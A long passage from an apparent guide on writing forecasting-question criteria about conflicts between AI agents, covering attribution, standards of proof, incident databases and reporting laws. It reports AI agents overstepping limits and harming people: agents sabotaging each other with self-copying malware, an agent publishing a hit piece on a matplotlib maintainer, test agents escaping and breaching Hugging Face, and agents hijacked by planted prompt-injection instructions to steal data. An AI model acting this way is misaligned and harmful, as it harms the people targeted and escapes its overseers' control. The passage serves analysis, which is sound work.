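Adding the word "AI" isn't enough, because companies use it for all kinds of software. Atherton and McGregor warn editors about this, but their own broad definition of an AI system allows rules and databases as components. It is better to require that a machine-learning model, rather than a rule fixed in advance, selected the action. The condition has to apply to the action because many products contain both models and fixed rules. For example, Waymo's taxis use machine learning to drive, but a fixed rule made them honk at each other.

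The fine print should make an exception for programs that an AI agent writes and starts by itself. In Anthropic's experiment, some agents sabotaged others with self-copying malware. Such malware may follow fixed rules once running, but an AI model chose to release it.

Requiring the agents to use AI has two main drawbacks. First, it excludes most past cases. The Wikipedia bots provide years of complete records, while the clashes between AI agents go back only to 2025, so a forecaster has much less to base an estimate on. Second, companies rarely disclose how their software makes decisions. If two firms' purchasing programs cancelled each other's orders all night, outsiders might be able to confirm this without learning whether either program used a model. That evidence could resolve a question Yes only if the question didn't require AI.

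The writer also has to decide whether both sides must be AI. If one is enough, the question will cover an AI agent that disables an ordinary malware scanner. If both must be AI, the question will be closer to the popular idea of AI against AI, but the resolver will need the same private information from two companies.

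## Establishing whose systems were involved

Even when everybody agrees that two systems clashed, outsiders may not know whose they were. Attribution means establishing which system acted, who built it, who ran it and whether a person directed it. News reports often treat this as a single fact, but a resolver may need up to four separate findings:

1. An AI carried out the action, and not a person or a program with fixed rules.
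2. The AI ran on a particular model.
3. A particular person or company had deployed it.
4. The deployer intended the action, or did not.

Whether it is harder to show that an AI acted or to identify who runs it depends on the case. In the invented milk dispute, the deployers' names are on the orders, but it is hard to show that an AI model chose the cancellations. When an agent posts online under a made-up name, readers may be fairly sure that it is an AI but have no idea who runs it.

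A question should require proof only of the facts that determine its answer. "Will an AI agent break into a hospital's computers?" requires proof that an AI agent did it, but not of who deployed it. The model matters only if the question is about a particular developer, and it is weak evidence of who deployed the agent. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents started from the same release share a model hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's weights. A question about agents from rival companies requires proof that the deployers were different, but it may not require their names.

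Intention is the most troublesome of the four. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls harm unintentional if the deployer did not seek it, even if the deployer was careless. In one example, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers. In another, an agent reads a web page containing planted instructions and starts stealing data. The deployer did not intend the theft, but whoever planted the instructions did. A question about agents acting without human direction should therefore rule out direction by anyone, including a stranger who hijacks the agent.

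### The odds of settling everything

Suppose public evidence settles each of the four findings in 80% of cases, and the findings are independent. It will then settle all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases. A clash between two systems needs eight findings, so public evidence will settle all of them in 0.8⁸, or 17%, of cases.

A question about autonomous agents from different deployers requires only five facts: that an AI acted on each side (two facts), that no person directed either action (two more), and that the deployers were different. This nearly doubles the figure, to 0.8⁵, or 33%.

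The 80% is invented, and treating the findings as independent is a simplification. The evidence could settle all four findings in anywhere from 20% of cases, if no case failed on more than one finding, to 80%, if the same cases failed on every finding. The real figure for one system is probably above 41%, because logs and admissions tend to settle several findings together. This overlap helps less when there are two systems, since two companies usually hold the logs. Even if each company's logs settled everything about its own agent, and each company independently published them 80% of the time, the public would see both sets in only 64% of cases.

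### PromptLock

On August 27, 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model wrote small scripts, which PromptLock ran to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

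ESET had found the files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload software to check it for malware. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the files were a prototype built by a research team at New York University (NYU), which had uploaded it during routine testing without clearly marking where it came from. The prototype didn't work outside the laboratory. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the study, attributed the alarm to an "erroneous belief" that the software was already in circulation.

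ESET identified the model correctly and called PromptLock a proof of concept in its announcement, but it didn't know who had written the program or why. Some retellings overstate the mistake. iTnews, for example, writes that the company took the files for working ransomware by malicious actors. The date of the correction is uncertain. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned the truth after two days, but the update that ESET added to its research post is dated September 3, a week after the press release.

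ESET still describes the samples as the first known AI-powered ransomware, so a question on whether a security firm would report such ransomware in August 2025 would correctly resolve Yes. If the question were whether criminals had used it, the correct resolution would be No, but someone resolving it in a hurry that August could easily have been misled by the headlines.

### The matplotlib agent

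In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name and accusing him of gatekeeping. Nobody knew who ran it. (The target was a person, so this wasn't a conflict between two systems, but it is a good test of attribution.)

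The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the post in which Shambaugh examined the operator's account. The operator described the agent as a social experiment and said it ran on OpenClaw with little supervision. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and said they reacted afterwards only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

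One sentence in the operator's statement reads, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It comes between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". A resolver who went strictly by the published words would have treated the sentence as an admission that the operator told the agent what to say.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. So even with the operator's cooperation, outsiders can't tell how much of the agent's belligerence came from a person.

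Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he pointed out that the proposal, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have written them. But outsiders had no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, and the operator could have sent it messages throughout. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

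These odds show why the findings aren't independent. Shambaugh was 95% sure that an AI agent was involved. The chance that nobody directed the attack was 75/95, or about 79%, if an agent was involved, and zero if not.

Press coverage was a poor substitute for logs. 404 Media reported that Ars Technica, a technology news site, had withdrawn an article about the case because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

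### Who holds the evidence

An agent's logs are the best evidence, but outsiders usually don't have all of them. Chocron and colleagues explain how the logs are split when a vendor hosts the agent's model. The vendor records the model's inputs and outputs, with the time, session and account, but can't see what the agent did next. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the session or account behind them. The deployer can see both the vendor's side and the victim's, but may have good reasons not to publish what it has. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's announcement came five days after the victim's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

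A company that admits its agent did damage is usually telling the truth, because the admission invites lawsuits and bad publicity. If the company adds that nobody told the agent to do it, that claim deserves more suspicion, because it may get the company or an employee out of trouble. Shambaugh noted that the operator in the matplotlib case had the same incentive.

Victims know what happened to their systems, but they have an interest in making the attacker sound formidable. Their account of the attack may also differ from the other side's. The Record noted that Hugging Face's account began with a malicious dataset, while OpenAI's described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The two companies still agreed about whose agents were responsible, so criteria should require sources to agree only on the fact in question.

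Security firms often say how confident they are in their judgments. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* reserves "high confidence" for judgments based on consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and a low potential for deception. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible but not well enough corroborated, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or questionable. Sophos warns that even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong.

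These labels aren't probabilities, and organizations apply them differently. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University found that American intelligence agencies agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". A question writer shouldn't translate "high confidence" into 90%, and should accept the phrase only from an organization that publishes its definition.

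Careful methods can also be too slow for a forecasting question. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, normally watches a suspected group for at least six months before attributing its activity to one actor. It rates each source's reliability from A to F and each piece of information from 1 to 6, and wants strong evidence from several reliable sources before it names anyone. This suits spying campaigns that continue for months. A single isolated event usually isn't enough for even the lowest of Unit 42's three levels of attribution, so a one-night fight between two agents might never reach it.

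A firm may also publish less than it believes. Reuters reported that Palo Alto had removed China's name from a study of a large espionage campaign (Claims Journal, February 2026). Two anonymous sources said that the researchers were confident of the link to China, but executives feared retaliation against staff or clients after China banned the firm's software. In the published version, Palo Alto blamed a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". The company replied that "Attribution is irrelevant", and a spokesperson later called the suggested connection to the ban "speculative and false". AI companies and their customers will face similar pressures when the agent at fault belongs to a business partner.

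Courts can compel people to hand over evidence, but they are slow. The charges that changed the account of the 2010 crash came five years after it. Courts also decide only the case before them. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* says that intelligence assessments and courts use different standards of proof, so a firm could be right to report a finding with high confidence even if a prosecutor can't prove it.

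Detection software is the weakest of these sources for attribution. ESET's scanner can recognize PromptLock files, but a match doesn't reveal that a university made them. A program that detects AI writing may correctly flag a blog post as AI-written, but a person could have asked a chatbot to write it. Companies that sell their own detection tools also have little reason to publicize the tools' errors. At most, a detector's result can support other evidence that an AI was involved.

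### Identifiers and activity logs

Better records would make it easier to establish whose systems were involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving each agent a unique, verifiable identifier and time-limited credentials that show who authorized the agent and for what. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes logging every action and every message between agents. It would also give each running copy of a model its own lasting identifier, because a model label can't distinguish between copies.

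The most developed scheme is for web traffic. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard dated September 1, the agent signs each request with a secret key and gives the address of a page that lists the matching public key. The website fetches that key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the signer holds the secret key that matches the one listed on that page.

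The draft states that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Signing is optional, and an agent with a bad reputation can set up a new address. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the platform running the agent may be the one that signs, while an individual user gives the orders, so the signature identifies the platform but not the deployer.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that hasn't identified itself. An investigator plants a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it. The model's vendor then searches its logs from a narrow period for that string to find the account. If the deployer rewrites incoming text to remove such strings, the investigator can instead use features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call.

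The investigator secretly draws these features from a larger set, and the vendor looks for a minimum number of matches. Suppose the investigator draws 5 of 20 features and the vendor needs 3 matches. A deployer who removes any 5 of the 20 will escape detection about 7% of the time. Removing 10 raises this to 50% but probably leaves the agent unable to do its job.

The method doesn't work on a model that runs on the deployer's own machines, as PromptLock's did. It also requires the investigator to reach the agent while it is still active, and the vendor to cooperate. Even then, the answer goes to an authorized investigator, not the public, so a resolver may still not learn it.

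Few agents were easy to trace at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while six imitated an ordinary person's browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Ten offered detailed records of their actions to their users, but not to whoever they had dealt with.

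Adoption has grown in 2026. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agents' traffic, that an Amazon service for running agents signs by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. However, it describes the practice as niche on the open web. A question that required a verified identifier from each agent would currently exclude most clashes, including any in which an agent had a reason to hide its identity.

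### Wording for a standard of proof

The criteria should state what evidence is enough, and apply the same standard to each finding that the question needs. This wording offers three routes:

> A fact about who or what acted counts as established if at least one of the following is public by the resolution date: (a) a statement by the deployer that its own system took the action, if the deployer is named or supplies logs that an outside investigator has checked; (b) a court, regulator or government investigation's conclusion that states the fact; or (c) technical reports by two organizations that state the fact outright or with high confidence, if each organization examined original evidence without relying on the other's analysis and there is no credible denial. For (b), a guilty plea counts, but an arrest, complaint or indictment does not. For (c), a denial is credible if a named party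 with access to the evidence disputes the fact and gives a reason that others can check.

Under the last sentence, neither "Attribution is irrelevant" nor "Speculative and false" would block the third route. The first isn't a denial, and the second is a denial that gives others nothing to check. Without this sentence, any company could block the route with a one-line statement.

The three routes are poorly suited to showing that nobody directed an agent, because it is hard to prove that an instruction never existed. Adding a default to the question is more practical: "If a named deployer states that no person chose or approved the action, the resolver will accept this unless public evidence contradicts it." A named company that lies about this risks being found out in court, while an anonymous operator risks very little. The resolver will sometimes accept a false statement, but without the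 default the question could hardly ever resolve Yes.

The table applies each route to past cases.

| Case | Admission | Official finding | Two technical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | Established within about a week that NYU researchers had made it | None known | ESET's report alone would not have been enough |
| matplotlib agent | Not enough: anonymous operator, no full logs | None known | Not enough: outsiders had only public GitHub records |
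| hackerbot-claw | Not enough: only the account's description of itself | None known | Established the attacks, but not that an AI carried them out |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Established on July 21, 2026 that the agents were OpenAI's | None known | August 26 at the earliest |
| GTG-1002 | None from the hackers | None known | Not enough: the analysis came from Anthropic alone |
| 2010 crash | Sarao's guilty plea in 2016 | The same plea | The 2010 accounts did not identify Sarao |

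Admissions settle the most cases here, and do so fastest. But the standard is strict. The matplotlib attack doesn't meet it, although Shambaugh thought the attack was 75% likely to be an agent's own work. Nor does the standard establish that Claude did most of the hacking for GTG-1002, which few people dispute. A question with this wording is therefore likely to resolve Yes less often than the events occur.

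A writer who finds this too strict could accept a developer's statement that its model took part, since the developer can read its own logs. That would be enough to establish the model's involvement in GTG-1002. The developer has mixed motives, because a report of misuse is embarrassing but also advertises what the model can do. Its statement shouldn't be enough to establish who the hackers were or how much of the attack they directed, because the developer has to infer both from one side of the evidence.

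## Choosing the record that settles the question

Besides setting a standard of proof, the question has to state where the resolver will look for evidence. Nobody keeps a public register of conflicts between AI agents, so the candidates are databases of AI incidents, crash reports for automated vehicles, and the incident reports that new laws require from AI developers. These sources all track harm and were not designed to show which systems were fighting each other.

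### How the AI Incident Database works

The AI Incident Database is the most obvious candidate because its editors follow published rules, which Atherton and McGregor revised in October 2026. In the database, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is a numbered record of one event, with the editors' own short account and the reports attached. The editors normally add a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's findings about the same event as another report under the existing ID.

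Counting reports as incidents inflates the total. Globaia's *The Risks* puts the database at over 5,000 entries, which is probably the number of reports, since the highest incident ID on the database's front page in mid-November 2026 was 1828.

Editors create an incident ID if they can answer yes to five questions:

1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
2. Was an identifiable AI system involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
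3. Did the AI help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause. If an AI company leaks its employees' data because somebody set ordinary file permissions wrongly, the leak fails the test. The invented milk dispute passes because the shops would have had milk if the purchasing agent had not cancelled the orders.

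Near harm means the AI helped start a chain of events that could easily have caused harm, and something outside the system stopped it. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

This rule is hard to apply when one AI stops another. When the Claude reviewer at ambient-code refused hackerbot-claw's instructions, it was both an outside obstacle to the attacker and a working safeguard for the project. Atherton and McGregor allow a failed attack to count as a near harm if a real target was in credible danger, but they warn editors against counting every blocked attempt. So careful editors could disagree about whether to list the ambient-code case.

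The database records issues and variants separately from ordinary incidents. An issue is a hazard that has not yet led to harm, such as a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to attack. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a known incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced both categories in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, partly because they expected generative models to produce large numbers of near-identical incidents. If the same two purchasing agents came into conflict every week for a year, editors could record one incident and 51 variants, and a question that counted incident IDs would count only one.

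Editors date an incident by the first of these that they can establish:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the first public report of the harm
6. the publication date of the main source

The lower steps can change an event's date by months. The database's *AI agent systems* page dates the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to November 13, 2025, when Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. A question about incidents dated before November 2025 would have excluded it. Dates can also be wrong, as in the entry for the $23.7 million book.

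For a question writer, the most important rule is that the database records allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". One adequate source is enough for an entry, and editors use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" to mark claims that nobody has established. An entry can therefore fall far short of a standard that requires an admission, an official finding or two technical reports.

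Editors may also revise, reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. An entry written during PromptLock's first week could reasonably have described it as a criminal tool, and a question resolved on that text would have preserved the mistake.

### Which conflicts the database would list

The database's rules and the working test for conflict each admit some cases that the other excludes. The database leaves out conflicts that do no consequential harm, so FrescoBot and Mathbot's two years of undoing each other's edits would probably not qualify. Editors don't normally list an outage unless it had serious effects, however many users complain. They might need evidence of real losses before accepting even the milk dispute.

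The database also normally excludes tests that stay inside a laboratory, such as Anthropic's experiment with three rival agents. A test can qualify if it reaches outsiders. In Incident 1828, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs in late October 2026 tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that had not approved the first of the events. This practice matches the advice to exclude tests only if their effects stay inside the test environment.

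Most of what the database does list doesn't involve conflict between agents. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incident IDs added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27 IDs, and political influence operations for 25. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which covers attacks by people using AI as well as any conflict between agents.

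A resolver can't filter for conflicts, because no field marks two AI systems as opponents. The four main fields name the developer, the deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems implicated. An attacking agent and the AI it attacked would both go in the last field, and so would two systems that were cooperating. Incident 1537 concerns two Waymo taxis that allegedly contributed to a collision with a cyclist. In Incident 1556, somebody reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the Grok chatbot transfer $200,000 in tokens. A search for entries with two AI systems could return both incidents, although neither title describes one AI acting against another.

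The database also shows which entities appear in the same incidents, but Atherton and McGregor warn that this establishes only a shared context. The resolver therefore has to read the attached reports, which often lack the evidence needed to settle the question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which excludes an agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

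Counts are even less dependable than single entries, because editors may list both a campaign and any part of it that has its own victim, date or consequences. They could reasonably record the hackerbot-claw campaign as one incident and the damage to Trivy as another. A single attacker would then satisfy a question requiring two incidents.

Events often don't divide naturally into incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. One could count this as a single incident or as one incident per family. The start date is also unclear, because nobody has established exactly when the algorithm entered the process.

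Tags and totals can change without any new event. The October guide expanded the list of standard tags, including the one for agent systems, but editors don't have to research missing system tags when they open an old record. If someone later adds the agent tag to older incidents, the count of "agent incidents in 2025" will rise. Merging two names for one company can also change that company's count.

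Editors may also depart from any rule when following it would make a record less accurate, legible or fair to the evidence. That is sensible for an archive, but a forecaster can't deduce from the guide exactly what editors will do. Criteria that depend on the database should therefore refer to what it shows at a stated time, not to what its rules seem to require.

### Size, growth and lag

The AI Incident Database has been growing faster. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covers IDs 1153 to 1253, a range of 101. The database added 108 in the next three months, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. If editors used every number up to 1828, they added another 210 in the following three and a half months, or about 60 a month, compared with 34 a month a year earlier. The highest ID isn't an exact count of incidents, since editors sometimes merge or remove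 records.

Some of this growth comes from what the editors choose to search for. At least 15 of the entries added from May to July concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports about the country's election prompted a search of the local press for earlier cases. If an editor searched for clashes between agents in the same way, a dozen could appear in a month, and a question about the number listed would resolve Yes because of one person's research.

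The same work accounts for much of the reporting lag, the time between an event and its appearance in the source. Editors added incidents 1471 to 1592 between May and July 2026, and 119 of them have a date. Of these, 41 happened during those months, 31 happened earlier in 2026, and 47 happened before 2026. So about 39% of the dated incidents were at least four months old when they reached the database.

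The lag varies too much for an average to be useful. Trajectory's agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website in late October, and the database's front page listed the incident by mid-November. The same page listed a Taiwanese romance scam that began in 2022 and led to 57 indictments on September 2, 2026. Atherton notes that several important developments involving AI agents in late July missed the cutoff for that quarter's list.

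A conflict between two famous companies' agents would probably appear within weeks, because reporters would cover it and somebody would submit the articles. A conflict between two dairies' agents might take a year to appear, or never appear. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language reports, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organizations to be underrepresented. They add that a lack of records isn't evidence that a sector has had no incidents.

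### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to do what the AI Incident Database's editors do by hand. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model writes the titles, summaries and labels.

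The monitor's definition of an AI incident suits conflicts between agents better than most. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems" leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, so it would include two agents that damaged a company by fighting each other. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

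The monitor is also much faster than the database, because its software runs every day and processes events from the previous one to four days. But this speed means it handles slow disclosures badly. The OECD says articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be listed as a separate event. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in five days after the victim disclosed it, so the monitor could easily have one entry about an unknown intruder and another about OpenAI's agents. A question that counted entries might then count the intrusion twice.

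The OECD's *AIM* can date an entry by the news coverage instead of the event. It gives the date November 10, 2026 to an entry about an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health department's website, but the break-in happened in June. In November, the news was that the prime minister had announced an AI safety regulator. The regulator will require companies to report incidents rapidly, and may eventually become a useful source itself.

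The sorting is loose as well. The hazards listed for that day include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts and a prediction that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Many entries have an autonomy label that is relevant to questions about autonomous agents, but a model assigns it from a few news articles. The model gave the highest level, "human-out-of-the-loop", to both the Australian break-in and a proposed Bulgarian system, not yet in use, for reviewing disability decisions.

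By mid-November, the OECD monitor held about 19,051 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's highest ID. The OECD gives the monitor's growth rate as around 10 entries a day in one part of its description and 30 in another. The total was about 17,629 when the latest item on the OECD page was from September 14, and about 18,935 when the latest was from November 10, an average of 23 a day. Even that average may not be a reliable guide to past years, because the OECD is still reprocessing entries from before November 2024 with its current method.

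The OECD says it doesn't verify the articles. The monitor is good for finding candidate events quickly, but a Yes shouldn't depend on its labels or totals.

The incident tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would not work as a backup if the AI Incident Database stopped publishing. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify incidents from that database, so it would have nothing new to classify.

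### Crash reports and legal reporting duties

Companies must by law report some events, so official reports should be more complete than collections of news. Whether these reports help a forecaster depends on what the authorities publish.

Crash reports are the most open record. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the reports as downloadable files. One crash can appear in several reports, and companies can withhold the description of what happened as confidential business information. The order covers only crashes, so it would not include two delivery robots that blocked each other's path, or the honking taxis in San Francisco. When a Waymo car hits a sidewalk robot, the car's operator may have to report it, but the robot isn't a motor vehicle, so there may be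 no report from the robot's operator. These files could settle whether two automated vehicles collided, but they would rarely show that one was obstructing the other.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, but those reports also go to the state, not the public.

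California's narrow definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified on that last ground, but agents cancelling each other's milk orders would not. Even if a developer reported a conflict between agents, an anonymized total would not reveal it. A writer could sensibly ask how many incidents the first Californian summary will include, but not whether any was a conflict.

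The EU AI Act has a broader definition and a less certain timetable. Its *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers (the Act's word for developers) of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure.

It is unclear whether anybody has to file a report under *Article 73* before December 2027, so a question that closes earlier shouldn't rely on one. One online edition of the Act still gives August 2, 2026 as the article's start date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), however, reports that a July amendment postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those covered by existing product legislation to August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*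 says the postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. These deadlines are short enough for almost any forecasting question, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports.

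It is debatable whether the EU's definition of a serious incident covers a clash between AI agents. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), defines a serious incident, as the AI Act does, as an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence. They want it to recognize harm caused by systems reacting to each other, as with the German petrol stations' pricing algorithms, where no single system had failed.

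Their criticism is stronger for price spirals than for attacks. If one agent disables another that runs part of a power grid, the word "indirectly" probably covers the resulting blackout. The practical difficulty is that each developer reports on its own system. Orrick adds that the AI Office will receive reports on systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, while other reports go to national authorities. Two reports on the same clash could therefore go to different offices, with neither describing the other agent.

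| Source | Coverage | When the public sees it | Would a clash between agents count? | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near harm involving AI | Days to years after the event | If it caused harm or near harm | Editors revise, merge and remove entries, but publish downloadable copies |
| OECD monitor | News about harm and possible harm | Usually within days of the news | If it caused or could cause harm | Models write the labels, and the OECD is reprocessing old entries |
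| US crash reports | Certain crashes of automated vehicles | In periodic files, with some descriptions withheld | Only if vehicles crashed | The regulator can amend its order |
| California and New York | The gravest incidents with the most powerful models | California: anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Rarely, and the summary wouldn't show it | Set by law, but new |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with high-risk systems and the most capable models | No duty to publish | If serious harm followed | The timetable has already changed once |

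### Asking what happened or what a source will list

A writer can ask whether a conflict will happen ("Will one company's AI agent disable another's in 2027?") or whether a named source will list one ("Will the AI Incident Database list such a case by April 2028?"). The answer to the second question depends on reporters, editors and the database's rules as well as on what happens.

The second kind is far easier to resolve because the resolver only has to check one website. It works well when what the source publishes is itself of interest, or when a program has to resolve hundreds of questions without human help. But the question can resolve No after a well-documented conflict that no editor added to the site, or Yes because of an allegation that later proves false. Many platforms let a resolver consult any credible source unless the criteria rule this out, so a writer who wants only one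 source to count has to state that in the criteria.

For conflicts between agents, it is usually better to ask what happened. The databases have no field for conflict, and the legal reports are mostly secret, so no existing source can replace the resolver's judgment. The question can still use them as places to look:

> This question resolves Yes if a conflict that fits the definition above took place between January 1 and December 31, 2027, and evidence that meets the standard of proof is public by March 31, 2028. Later evidence does not count. The resolver may use any public source. An entry in the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor is a reason to look for evidence, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a Yes. If a source has disappeared, the resolver may use a copy archived by March 31, 2028.

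The three months after the end of 2027 allow for late disclosures. That would have been enough time for the Hugging Face case, where the public learned about the obstruction among OpenAI's agents 44 days after the intrusion ended, and for GTG-1002, which Anthropic announced about two months after detecting it. But Sarao's part in the 2010 crash took almost five years to emerge. No practical waiting period would cover a delay that long, so the criteria need a date after which new evidence can't change the answer.

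This wording needs no fallback source, because it doesn't depend on any one publication. A question about what a source will list does, and its headline should name the source so that nobody mistakes it for a question about the world:

> This question resolves Yes if, at 12:00 UTC on April 1, 2028, the AI Incident Database's website shows an entry with an incident ID, an incident date in 2027, and a title or description that states or alleges that one AI system blocked, disabled or damaged another. The resolver will save a copy of the entry. Later additions and changes do not count. If every report attached to an entry contradicts its incident date, the resolver will use the date given in the reports. If the website is unavailable at that time, the resolver will use the latest database export or archived copy from the previous 60 days. If neither exists, the resolver will annul the question.

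The question sets a fixed time because entries change. Without it, two resolvers who looked a week apart could reach different answers, and someone could ask to reopen the question whenever an editor rewrote a description. The saved copy lets others check the decision after the page has changed.

The wording allows an older export of the same database only if the website is down, because an export may be missing the newest entries. Switching to the OECD's monitor partway through would change what people had been forecasting, since it includes hazards and uses different rules for dates.

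The exception for wrong dates gives the resolver discretion only where all the reports agree that the entry is mistaken. It would stop a typing error from moving an old event into 2027, but it would not help with GTG-1002, whose date came from a choice between two defensible days.

The wording also relies on the title and description, which is a weakness. Editors aim for a description of about 500 characters and leave out most details. A summary that short of the Hugging Face intrusion would have to cover OpenAI's test, the escape and the stolen credentials, and would probably not mention that some agents tried to stop the others. A writer who wants such cases to count can let the resolver read the attached reports too. But each report may be dozens of pages long, and the resolver would again have to decide what happened.

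## How platforms settle disputed questions and guard against gaming

When the criteria require the resolver to use judgment, the resolution also depends on the platform's rules. Metaculus publishes its rules in detail. Prediction markets settle disputes differently, and a wrong resolution costs traders money. The chance to profit also gives people a reason to cause the event, tamper with the evidence or bet on what they have learned at work.

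### How Metaculus reads a question

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve its public questions, and question writers can't assign that role to themselves or other members. The administrators follow the written criteria whenever they can. If the criteria have two reasonable readings, the combined forecast will be less useful because it mixes answers to two different questions.

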